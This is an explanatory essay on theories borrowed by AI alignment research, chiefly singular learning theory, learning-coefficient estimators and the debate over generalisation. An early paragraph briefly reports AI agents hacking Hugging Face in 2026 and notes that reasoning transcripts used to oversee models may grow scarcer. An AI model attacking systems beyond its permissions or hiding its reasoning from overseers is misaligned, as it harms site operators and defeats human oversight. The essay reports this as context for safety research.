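# Academic theories borrowed by AI alignment research: what carried over and what was lost

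## Six borrowed theories and the problems they were brought in to solve

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Researchers in the field work mostly on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that a computer tunes automatically on examples. They adapted several of their main tools from theories that statisticians, decision analysts, psychologists and economists had built for other purposes before the field existed.

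Much of the demand for these theories arises because developers don't fully understand their own products. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people design the procedure by which a network learns but do not specify what it learns. A developer can inspect every number in a trained network and still be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. For now, safety teams often resort to reading the text a model writes while it reasons. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning about the attack, according to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026). Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so this evidence may become scarcer.

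Researchers also want to know in advance what an agent, an AI system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal, has reason to do. Levine gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. It could deliver a bomb if it had a different goal, and even with the right goal, it will set the pizza down in traffic if its map mislabels a highway as the destination.

A further problem is how to train on human judgement, since nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) summarises the usual method. Developers first train the model further on examples of good answers. People then compare the model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs. Finally, they train the first model to produce outputs that score well. Whether this gives people what they want depends on how well the scores represent their judgement.

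Researchers largely work on these problems by trial and error. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers that dangerous. Its *Learning Theory* argues that without a theory of training, developers build ever more general systems while hoping that training happens to produce the outcome they want. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds a practical reason to develop such a theory, since a mature one could guide the design of models as well as their oversight.

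Inventing such a theory from scratch is slow, while a borrowed one comes with definitions, proofs and often software. Herfeld's *Model Transfer in Science* surveys why some mathematical models are used in several sciences. Two of the properties most often credited are generality, meaning that the model does not depend on one subject matter, and tractability, meaning that people can calculate with it. Biologists' equations for predators and prey, for example, have also been used to describe the growth of cancer cells and the business cycle. AISI hopes for something similar in its own field. Its *Computational Complexity Theory* gives entropy, the concept that made information theory tractable, as the example to follow.

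### Basic concepts

Suppose a phone company predicts how long a repair will take from the distance to the customer, using the straight line hours = *a* + *b* × kilometres. The numbers *a* and *b* are the model's *parameters*. A large language model, a network that generates text, has billions of parameters.

The *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data. Suppose the company has records of two repairs, one at 1 km that took 3 hours and one at 2 km that took 5. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the line predicts 2 and 3 hours, so its errors are 1 and 2 hours. The average squared error, a common choice of loss, is 2.5. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the loss is zero.

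*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) trains a model in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss on a random batch of data. If training starts again from *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, and the first batch contains only the second repair, the squared error falls fastest when *b* rises twice as much as *a*. A step might therefore lead to *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1.4, which moves the prediction from 3 hours to 4. SGD then repeats this with another random batch.

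The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it measures how steeply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. For the two repairs it is

| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 3 |
| *b* | 3 | 5 |

and the curvature differs greatly with direction. From the best fit, raising *a* by 1 while lowering *b* by 0.6 increases the loss by only 0.1, because the two changes nearly cancel. Raising *a* by 0.6 and *b* by 1 increases it by about 4.7. The data therefore fix some combinations of the parameters far more tightly than others.

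A *Bayesian posterior* is the probability distribution over parameters that results from updating a prior, an initial distribution, on the data. If the company at first considers *b* = 1 and *b* = 2 equally likely, and its records are four times as probable under *b* = 2, the posterior probability of *b* = 2 is 80%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes Bayesian learning as a change of opinion about all parameter values at once, in which the distribution starts out diffuse and further data rule values out. SGD instead arrives at one setting of the parameters and assigns no probabilities to the alternatives.

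A *causal graph* has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to any other it directly affects. If storms both break phone lines and slow down traffic, arrows run from "storm" to "broken lines" and from "storm" to "traffic", but no arrow connects "broken lines" and "traffic". Slow traffic is then evidence of broken lines, but slowing traffic by closing a road will not break any. Drawing the arrows requires prior knowledge. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the graph as a set of assumptions, which an analyst needs because the full mechanism behind the data is usually unobserved.

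### The six theories

Alignment researchers use four of the borrowed theories mainly to explain why a trained model behaves as it does. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to extend Bayesian statistics to models in which different parameters can give identical predictions. Alignment researchers use it to track how structure forms in a network during training. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics around 1970 to measure how much a single observation can change an estimate. Researchers now also use them to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples.

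Causal mediation analysis was developed in psychology and epidemiology, and James Robins, Sander Greenland and Judea Pearl gave it its modern causal definitions. It was originally used to measure how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as how much of a drug's effect on heart attacks passes through blood pressure. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of neural networks, use an internal component of the network as the intermediate variable. In 1953, the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In machine learning, the members are the input features behind a prediction or the examples in a training set.

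To work out what an agent has reason to do, researchers borrowed influence diagrams, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised around 1980 to help people making decisions lay out their options, information and aims. The version now in use is a causal graph with added nodes for decisions and for utility, the quantity that the agent tries to maximise. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that an arrow into a decision in such a graph represents information the agent has when it decides. Researchers use the arrows to work out the agent's incentives.

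Training on human judgement borrows from statistical models of choice. The psychologist Louis Thurstone published one in 1927 to measure sensations and attitudes, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published another in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. Language model developers use the same mathematics to turn people's comparisons of answers into a reward model's scores.

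### Three questions for a borrowed theory

A theory's proofs do not automatically travel with its formulas. To find out what has survived the move, one can ask:

1. Which assumptions did the original proofs need, and do they hold in the new setting?
2. Which quantity were the proofs about?
3. What do people compute in practice?

In *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, the philosopher Humphreys (2019) argues for starting with assumptions. A resemblance between two fields may suggest a transfer, but he thinks the transfer is justified when the assumptions behind the mathematics hold in the new field. One of his examples is networks in which a few members have very many links. A well-known model derives this pattern by assuming that newcomers link to existing members in proportion to the links those members already have. Sidney Redner checked that assumption on more than a million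 citations in the journal *Physical Review* and found that it held for papers with up to a hundred citations. Researchers have also applied the model to the World Wide Web, but without conclusive evidence for the assumption. Other processes can generate the same pattern, so a good fit does not show that the assumed process produced it.

Herfeld argues that this account does not fully explain why models move between fields, because it leaves out the habits of the receiving field. Economists, for instance, have welcomed imported models mainly when these fitted their existing commitments, such as the concept of equilibrium. This objection concerns why people adopt a model, so it does not weaken Humphreys' point about what makes the adoption sound.

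The two remaining questions matter because a formula's meaning can change when researchers implement it as a program. Herfeld reports an argument by Wybo Houkes and Sjoerd Zwart that a model must both represent something and permit calculation, and that changes made to help the calculation can damage the representation. A proof may concern an infinite amount of data or an exact minimum of the loss, while the program named after it uses a finite sample and stops early. The proof then no longer guarantees the program's output, though the output may still be useful.

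### A test case: slow phone repairs

In *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, Hesterberg (2014) describes a legal case on which he consulted. Verizon maintained phone lines in parts of New York and had to repair them as quickly for its competitors' long-distance customers as for its own. The state regulator checked this with hundreds of statistical tests, each at the 1% level. If substantially more than 1% came out significant, Verizon would owe a large penalty. In one comparison, 23 repairs for a competitor's customers took 16.7 hours on average, against 8.4 hours for 1,664 repairs for Verizon's own. Both sets of times were skewed, with most repairs short and a few very long.

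The regulator used a *t* test, which is exact for samples of any size if the data are normally distributed (bell-shaped). Repair times are not, so the justification for using the test on them is the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of independent draws from one distribution with finite variance, suitably rescaled, approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. The sample for the competitor's customers was only 23, so the theorem gave little support for using the test on them.

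The theorem concerns a limit, but the regulator needed the probability that a gap this large would turn up by chance in these particular samples if Verizon treated both groups alike. It divided the gap by an estimate of the gap's random variation and looked up the result in the *t* distribution. It estimated that variation from Verizon's own customers alone, so that a few very long repairs for the competitor could not inflate the estimate. The resulting probability was 0.0044, well under the 1% cutoff.

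A permutation test computes the needed probability almost directly. It pools all the repair times, labels 23 of them "competitor" at random, records the gap between the two averages, and repeats this thousands of times. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The gap was at least as large as the real one in 1.71% of the random labellings, so the regulator's test found a violation at the 1% level but the permutation test on the same data did not. Hesterberg notes that the competitor's customers tended to wait longer even without the most extreme case, so the higher figure does not clear Verizon.

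The size of such errors is easiest to see when the true value is known. In *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, Owen (2025) drew 10,000 samples of ten values each from an exponential distribution, a standard skewed distribution, and computed the usual 95% interval for the mean from each sample. The true mean fell inside 90.0% of the intervals. Skewness causes this shortfall because a sample that misses the long tail has too low an average and too small a spread, so its interval is centered too low and is too short.

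A sharper theorem can recover much of what the limit hides. For large *n*, the gap between the actual and the nominal coverage of the 95% *t* interval is approximately

(0.058 / *n*) × (0.14 κ − 2.12 γ²),

where *n* is the sample size, γ the skewness and κ the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. For the exponential distribution γ is 2 and κ is 6. With *n* = 10 the formula gives a shortfall of about 4.5 percentage points, close to the 5 that Owen found by simulation.

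The sample size needed depends on the data and on how much error one can tolerate. Textbooks often recommend 30. One published guideline requires a nominal 95% interval to have at least 94% coverage, which takes about 128 observations for exponential data and at least 114,000 for some highly skewed data from online commerce. Hesterberg's stricter standard requires the interval's miss rate on each side to be within 10% of the intended rate, which takes 4,815 observations for exponential data.

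A tool can still work when its assumptions fail. Owen also recounts a study in which Pierre L'Ecuyer and colleagues tried several kinds of interval on 2,400 numerical integration problems. They counted a failure whenever a nominal 95% interval covered the true value fewer than 927 times in 1,000. The data were again far from normal, but the plain *t* interval failed only 3 times. The bootstrap *t*, which estimates the needed distribution by resampling the data, failed 81 times, although it had done better than the *t* interval on the exponential samples. The *t* interval works well on heavy-tailed data if the distribution is nearly symmetric, as it was for the integration estimates.

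## Watanabe's singular learning theory

Bayesian statistics has a large-sample theorem that plays the role the central limit theorem played in the Verizon case. Under this theorem, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting parameters when there is enough data. The proof requires a *regular* model. Neural networks are not regular, and Watanabe worked out what replaces the theorem for them.

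### Regular and singular models

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets two conditions. The model must be identifiable, meaning that no two parameter settings give the same predictions. Its Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as the parameters move, must also be positive definite everywhere. The loss in this theory is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the data. At parameters that reproduce the true distribution, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the expected loss, so the second condition means that the expected loss curves upward in every direction from those parameters. A model that fails either condition is singular.

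The phone company's linear model, hours = *a* + *b* × kilometres, is regular. Suppose the company replaces *b* with a product *u* × *v*. This is roughly the smallest possible neural network, which multiplies the input by *u* and the result by *v*. Setting *u* = 1 and *v* = 2 gives the same predictions as *u* = 4 and *v* = 0.5, so the model is not identifiable. The loss is also constant along the whole curve *uv* = 2, so the Hessian has a direction of zero curvature and the second condition fails too.

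Larger networks have many redundancies of this kind. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged, and a unit whose output weight is zero can have any input weights. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that after training, a deep network's loss generally curves in far fewer directions than the network has parameters.

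Two classical results fail as a consequence. One is asymptotic normality, the theorem that the posterior approaches a normal distribution with covariance *H*⁻¹/*n*, where *H* is the Hessian and *n* the number of examples. It fails because a Hessian with a flat direction has no inverse.

The other is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard way to compare models. Bayesians average the probability that a model assigns to the whole dataset over the prior, and the negative logarithm of that average is the *free energy*. Lower is better. For a regular model with *d* parameters and loss *L* at the best fit, the free energy is approximately

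*nL* + (*d*/2) log *n*.

The second term penalizes complexity. Carroll's *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* shows where its derivation fails. The derivation approximates the loss near its minimum with a quadratic and integrates, which gives (2π/*n*)^(*d*/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of *H*. The negative logarithm of this expression contains the penalty. In a singular model the determinant is zero, so the formula divides by zero.

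### The learning coefficient

Watanabe's replacement for *d*/2 comes from measuring volume. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1),

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, and the whole number *m* is its multiplicity. Lau and colleagues apply the same law to the neighbourhood of a single solution, and call the exponent there the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). In a regular model λ is *d*/2 and *m* is 1. In general λ is at most *d*/2.

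Four small losses show what else can happen. Here *u* and *v* run from −1 to 1.

| Excess loss | Parameters within ε | Volume | λ | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | a disc | πε | 1 | 1 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | a strip along a diagonal | about 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 |
| *u*²*v*² | a cross along both axes | 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 |
| *u*⁴ (one parameter) | an interval | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 |

The disc is the regular case. With (*u* + *v*)², only the sum matters, so the model effectively has one parameter and λ is 1/2. In both cases λ is half the number of curved directions, but this rule fails for *u*²*v*². Its Hessian at the origin is zero, which would make the effective number of parameters zero, yet the loss rises as soon as both parameters move. Its volume has a logarithm, and hence *m* = 2, because the two lines of perfect fit cross. The last loss, *u*⁴, has a single best parameter and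 no free direction, but it is very flat near the bottom.

Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as about the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when a small tolerance ε is halved. For *u*² + *v*², halving ε removes half the area of the region within tolerance, which corresponds to one extra bit. For *u*⁴, it removes only 16% of the region's length, which corresponds to a quarter of a bit.

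The volume is hard to compute directly for most losses, but it is easy when the excess loss is a product of even powers, *u*₁^(2*k*₁) *u*₂^(2*k*₂) ⋯, and the volume element carries a factor *u*₁^(*h*₁) *u*₂^(*h*₂) ⋯. Then λ is the smallest value of (*h* + 1)/(2*k*) among the variables, and *m* is the number of variables that attain it. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of variables bring any analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) into this form. For *u*² + *v*², substituting *u* = *r* and *v* = *rs* turns the loss into *r*²(1 + *s*²) and gives the area element a factor *r*. So λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches the earlier result for the disc. Geometers had already studied λ under the name real log canonical threshold, the RLCT in Carroll's title.

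### Free energy and generalisation

The posterior weights each parameter by a factor that falls exponentially with *n* times its excess loss, so parameters with an excess loss far above 1/*n* hardly count. The free energy therefore depends on the volume at ε = 1/*n*, which is proportional to *n*^(−λ) (log *n*)^(*m*−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula:

*F* ≈ *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n*,

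up to a term that stays bounded. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved it rigorously. It has the same shape as the BIC, with λ in place of *d*/2.

The formula also determines how well a Bayesian learner, which averages its predictions over the posterior, predicts new data. If the model can represent the true distribution, the learner's expected excess loss on the next example, called the Bayesian generalisation error, equals the expected growth in free energy from adding that example, minus the loss that the randomness of the data makes unavoidable. The difference between λ log(*n* + 1) and λ log *n* is about λ/*n*, so the error is also about λ/*n*. For a model with 10,000 parameters and 100,000 examples, the error is about 0.05 if the model is regular and about 0.001 if it is singular with λ = 100.

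These results require the examples to be independent draws from one distribution and the loss to be analytic. They also depend on the prior. Watanabe's *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* showed that if the prior vanishes at the singular points, the free energy returns to the BIC form. A further condition, relatively finite variance, requires among other things that all the best-fitting parameters give the same predictions. It holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

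### Bayesian phase transitions

The formula also applies to separate regions of parameter space, so it can be used to compare two kinds of solution. Suppose region A has loss 0.10 and λ = 2, while region B has a lower loss, 0.09, but λ = 10. If *m* = 1 in both and we ignore the bounded terms, the free energies are 0.10*n* + 2 log *n* for A and 0.09*n* + 10 log *n* for B. Their difference is the logarithm of the posterior odds between the two regions.

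| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 | over 10¹⁹ to 1 for A |
| 6,500 | 667.6 | 672.8 | about 190 to 1 for A |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 | about even |
| 7,700 | 787.9 | 782.5 | about 220 to 1 for B |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 | over 10¹¹ to 1 for B |

B's better fit gives it an advantage of 0.01 per example, or 0.01*n* in total, which grows much faster than its penalty of 8 log *n*. When *n* is small, the posterior is concentrated almost entirely in the region with the worse fit. It shifts to B within about a thousand examples around *n* = 7,100. This shift is called a Bayesian phase transition, by analogy with water freezing abruptly as the temperature falls gradually.

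The crossing point is less exact than it appears in the table. If the omitted bounded terms make B a hundred times less probable, the crossing point moves to about 7,600. It also varies from one dataset to another, because the losses in the formula are averages over the sample.

If two regions fit the data equally well, λ alone determines which one the Bayesian posterior favors in the long run. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used this to influence what networks learn. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. One solution checks that the brackets nest properly, and the other only checks that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both solutions classified the training data perfectly. When Wang and Murfet reweighted the data to raise the λ of one solution, the share of networks that learned each solution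 shifted. They trained the networks by gradient descent, and they describe the agreement between gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior as a hypothesis.

### Does the theory explain why networks generalise?

A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will usually predict new points badly. But a neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits does well on new images, even though it could also fit wrong labels. Some expositions of Watanabe's theory seemed to explain why: the posterior concentrates where λ is low, a low λ means few effective parameters and therefore a simple function, and simple functions generalise.

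Joar Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, attacked the step from low λ to simple functions. His counterexample is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials of degree four:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃*x* + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x*³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅*x*⁴.

Given the single data point (1, 1), the constant 1 and the function *x*⁴ both fit perfectly. Skalse argued that *x*⁴ has the lower λ because its coefficient is a product of five parameters, which can vary in many ways without changing the product. The learner would then favour the more complicated function despite satisfying every assumption of the theory.

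Murfet replied in the comments that he was not sure how the values of λ compared in this example. They can be compared using a rule that Aoyagi (2025) proved in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, which says that learning coefficients add up when separate groups of parameters control separate parts of the loss. Each of the polynomial's five coefficients has its own parameters. If there are enough data to determine all five, each contributes 1/2 to λ, whether its target is one (a smooth surface, like the curve *uv* = 2) or zero (like *u*²*v*² in the table). So λ is 5/2 for the constant, for *x*⁴ and for the powers in between. Only *m* differs, at 11 for the constant and 7 for *x*⁴, and since a larger *m* lowers the free energy, the constant has a slight advantage. If all the data lie at *x* = 1, λ is 1/2 for every solution. Skalse's example therefore doesn't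 work as written.

His general point does hold, and a model with one parameter shows it. Let *f*(*x*) = *c*³ + (1 − *c*³)*x*⁴. Every value of *c* fits the point (1, 1). If the true function is *x*⁴, at *c* = 0, the loss grows like *c*⁶ and λ is 1/6. If it is the constant 1, at *c* = 1, λ is 1/2. Under a uniform prior on *c* from −1 to 2, *c*³ is about twelve times as likely to lie within 1/8 of 0 as within 1/8 of 1, so this learner is biased towards *x*⁴, the more complicated function.

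Murfet readily agreed that such models exist. In his view λ was never meant to measure how complicated a function is in itself, as the length of the shortest program that computes it would. It measures how costly it is to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model. He then divided the puzzle of generalisation in two:

1. How can a model with far more parameters than the BIC would tolerate generalise well at all?
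2. Why do neural networks, out of all such models, actually do so on natural data?

Murfet thought that the theory came close to answering the first question. The large-sample limit, the technical conditions and the step from Bayesian learning to ordinary training still need to be justified. He conceded that existing results were far from answering the second question, though he had met people who believed otherwise, and he accepted Skalse's criticism of how the theory's advocates had presented it. He now valued the theory mainly for understanding phase transitions and the structure that emerges in training.

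Skalse granted the first point, though he had never found it very mysterious. He called his polynomial pathological and thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks. He also agreed that the theory would probably help explain sudden changes in training. But he still denied that its mathematics establishes the link to simplicity. His own explanation is that far more parameter settings of a neural network produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that training resembles drawing at random from the settings that fit the data.

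Skalse argued that the theory abstracts away from the prior and the way parameters map to functions, and so cannot explain what a particular learner will do. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected that λ depends on the prior, on that map and on the true distribution. Both have a point. The theorems hold for almost any map, so they do not distinguish neural networks from other models, but the value of λ for a given network does depend on its map. The question then becomes why λ is small for neural networks on natural data, and Skalse accepted that restating it this way was real progress.

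He also objected that the λ/*n* law concerns the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why learners generalise. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) likewise describes Watanabe's theory as inherently asymptotic and develops a version for finite samples. That helps with the objection about infinite data, but researchers must still work out λ for actual networks.

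### Known values of λ

The most complete results concern deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Aoyagi gives an exact formula for them. The table gives its values for networks with ten units in every layer and no constant terms, first where the true function is zero everywhere and then where it is an invertible linear map.

| Matrices | Parameters | *d*/2 | λ, truth zero | λ, truth invertible |
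|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 27.5 | 50 |

All four networks can represent the same functions, since a product of matrices is another matrix. The BIC would penalise the deepest network ten times as heavily as the shallowest. The correct penalty doesn't rise with depth, and it falls if the true function is simple. This illustrates Murfet's first answer, that extra parameters need not harm a Bayesian learner.

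Most real networks also apply a nonlinear *activation function* in each hidden unit. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has a kink at zero, so it is not analytic, which Skalse had raised as a further difficulty. For networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi avoids this problem by dividing the inputs into regions where the network is linear, then adding up values from the linear formula.

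*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers smooth activation functions, again with one hidden layer (the three layers include input and output). Kurumadani describes the bound as a shopping problem. In the simplest case, with one input, one output and a true function of zero, the budget is the number of hidden units. Each power of *x* in the activation function's Taylor series is an item whose price is its exponent. The bound on λ is half the number of items the budget can buy, starting with the cheapest.

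A network with one input and 100 hidden units has 200 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have λ = 100. If the activation function is tanh, a classic S-shaped function, its series contains only the odd powers 1, 3, 5 and so on. The first ten, up to 19, add up to exactly 100, the number of hidden units. Each adds 1/2 to the bound, so λ is at most 5, which matches the exact value known from earlier work. For swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, the powers are 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. The first ten add up to 91. The remaining 9 is 9/20 of the next power, 20, and adds that fraction of 1/2, so λ is at most about 5.2. With more inputs the bound can be loose. For the network of two 10 × 10 matrices in the table, it is 50, while the exact value is 37.5.

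These reductions depend heavily on the true function. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) studies networks whose activation function is a power of *x*. At well-behaved points, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of continuous symmetries, such as scaling one weight up and another down. It is lower where the network's output responds to parameter changes in fewer directions than usual. The smallest example computes *ba*^*r* *x*^*r* from two parameters, *a* and *b*. It has one symmetry, so λ is 1/2 for every true function except zero, where it is 1/(2*r*).

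In Graziani's networks, the symmetries that every setting shares explain only part of how low λ can go. The rest requires a truth that is special for the architecture, as zero is in most of these examples. This brings back Murfet's second question, which is whether natural images or text are special in this sense for the networks people train on them. No one has yet answered it with an exact value of λ.

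Exact values of the learning coefficient λ are hard to obtain even for tiny models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), for example, is about models with only two parameters. For large networks, researchers estimate λ by random sampling near a trained solution, and they check this method on linear networks, where exact values are known.

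## Applying a Bayesian theory to networks trained by gradient descent

Random sampling near a trained solution gives a number for any network, but it takes further argument to show that the number is λ and that a theory of Bayesian posteriors applies to a network trained by SGD.

### The estimator

Lau and colleagues start from the trained parameters *w*₀ and define a probability distribution over the parameters around them, with density proportional to

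exp(−*nβL*(*w*) − ½*γ*|*w* − *w*₀|²).

If β were 1 and the second term were missing, this would be the Bayesian posterior under a flat prior. The factor β is called the inverse temperature, and a posterior with β below 1 is *tempered*, which means that the loss counts for less and the distribution is wider. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log *n*. With a million examples *nβ* is about 72,000, so the distribution is roughly as wide as an ordinary posterior based on 72,000 examples. The second term works like a spring attached to *w*₀. It keeps the distribution near one solution, since a network usually has many. The estimate is

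λ̂ = *nβ* × (average loss over the distribution − loss at *w*₀).

The volume law explains why this should give λ. When *m* = 1, the volume of parameters with excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and the tempered posterior weights them by exp(−*nβ*ε). If we ignore the spring, the average excess loss is then exactly λ/(*nβ*), and multiplying by *nβ* gives λ.

To compute the average, Lau and colleagues draw parameters by *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011. It resembles SGD with added noise. Starting from *w*₀, each step changes the parameters by

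½*s* × (−*nβ* × gradient of the loss on a random batch + *γ*(*w*₀ − *w*)) + Gaussian noise of variance *s*,

where *s* is the step size. The program discards an initial stretch of the chain, called the burn-in, and averages the loss over the rest. Three settings need tuning:

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Spring strength *γ* | The chain leaves the neighbourhood of *w*₀ | The spring alone determines how far the draws spread |
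| Step size *s* | The chain barely explores | The chain diverges |
| Number of steps | The average depends on the starting point | The computation becomes expensive |

With the spring, a direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature μ adds ½ × *nβμ*/(*nβμ* + *γ*) to λ̂. If *nβμ* is a hundred times *γ*, the contribution is 0.495, close to the ½ that a constrained direction should add. If the two are equal, it is 0.25, and if *nβμ* is a hundredth of *γ*, it is 0.005. In effect, the estimator counts the directions in which *nβμ* is larger than *γ*.

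Watanabe proved in 2013 that an estimate of this form is correct on average in the limit of infinite data. His proof applies to a bounded region around a minimum, but the Gaussian term has no boundary. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian term leads to the same λ under suitable conditions on *γ*. The proof also requires *w*₀ to be a minimum. If training stopped before reaching one, the chain can reach parameters with lower loss than *w*₀, and λ̂ can be negative even though λ never is.

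### Tests where λ is known

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement with Aoyagi's formula. But that formula gives the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, and the solution being tested may have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a stricter benchmark from solutions whose own λ they could calculate. In networks of 100,000 to 100 million parameters, they used the most degenerate solutions, which have the lowest λ. They used more typical solutions only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is infeasible for larger ones.

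Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD with four related samplers. Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two adaptive versions, which rescale the steps using recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range and ranked two networks correctly more often. They recommend the version based on the RMSProp optimiser, partly because its failures are easy to see. When its step size is too large, its estimates rise far above *d*/2, the highest value λ can take. In a small transformer, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning.

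The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at typical ones, where the adaptive samplers overestimated it. This matters when researchers track λ̂ through training, because a change in the sampler's error could be mistaken for a change in the network.

Hitchcock and Hoogland regard SGLD's success near a solution as an open theoretical problem. Existing proofs that SGLD converges to the right distribution require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a linear network with *N* layers is a polynomial of degree 2*N*, so even with two layers the gradient grows like the cube of the distance. Mathematicians had already shown that the basic algorithm behind SGLD diverges under such growth.

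No comparable check exists for ordinary networks, so researchers mostly compare estimates made under similar conditions. For example, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different SGD settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower λ̂ and better accuracy on new images, even among networks whose training loss had fallen to zero.

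### One path or a whole posterior

Even a perfect estimate of λ describes only the loss around the trained parameters. The theorems on free energy and phase transitions describe where a posterior concentrates. To apply them to training, one needs a reason to think SGD ends up in the same places.

Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei gave such a reason in 2017 for a simple case. They assumed that SGD runs with a small constant learning rate, that it has settled near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, and that the noise from random batches is Gaussian with constant covariance. SGD then keeps fluctuating around the minimum, with a variance of about *ησ*²/(2*h*) in a direction with curvature *h*, where *η* is the learning rate and *σ*² is the variance of the batch gradient. The posterior variance in that direction is 1/(*nh*). The two variances agree if *η* = 2/(*nσ*²).

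With many parameters, a single learning rate can match SGD's spread to the posterior's only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, which it usually isn't. For a model that matches the true distribution, the variance of the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature *h*, so *h* cancels and SGD spreads equally far in all directions. The posterior instead spreads ten times as far in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Mandt and colleagues showed that adjusting the steps separately in each direction can correct the mismatch.

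No such adjustment helps where the loss is exactly flat. For example, the two-parameter network makes the same predictions everywhere on the curve *uv* = 2. The posterior spreads along the whole curve, subject to the prior. But at any point on the curve, every example's gradient along it is zero, so to first order neither the slope of the loss nor gradient noise moves SGD along the curve.

Samuel Smith and Quoc Le, also in 2017, argued that SGD's noise drives it towards broad minima, which have high Bayesian evidence, or equivalently low free energy. Their calculation used the BIC's quadratic approximation, which breaks down for singular models. They acknowledged the problem but thought it minor. Lau and colleagues reply that all but a very benign kind of degeneracy invalidates the approximation.

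Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, tried to extend the connection to degenerate minima. They compare SGD late in training to a fluid seeping through porous rock. A freely diffusing particle travels a distance proportional to the square root of time, but in porous rock it moves more slowly because it keeps running into dead ends. In their model, λ describes the shape of the pores, and the spectral dimension *d*ₛ describes how much of the available space SGD reaches. The distance travelled grows as time to the power *d*ₛ/(2λ).

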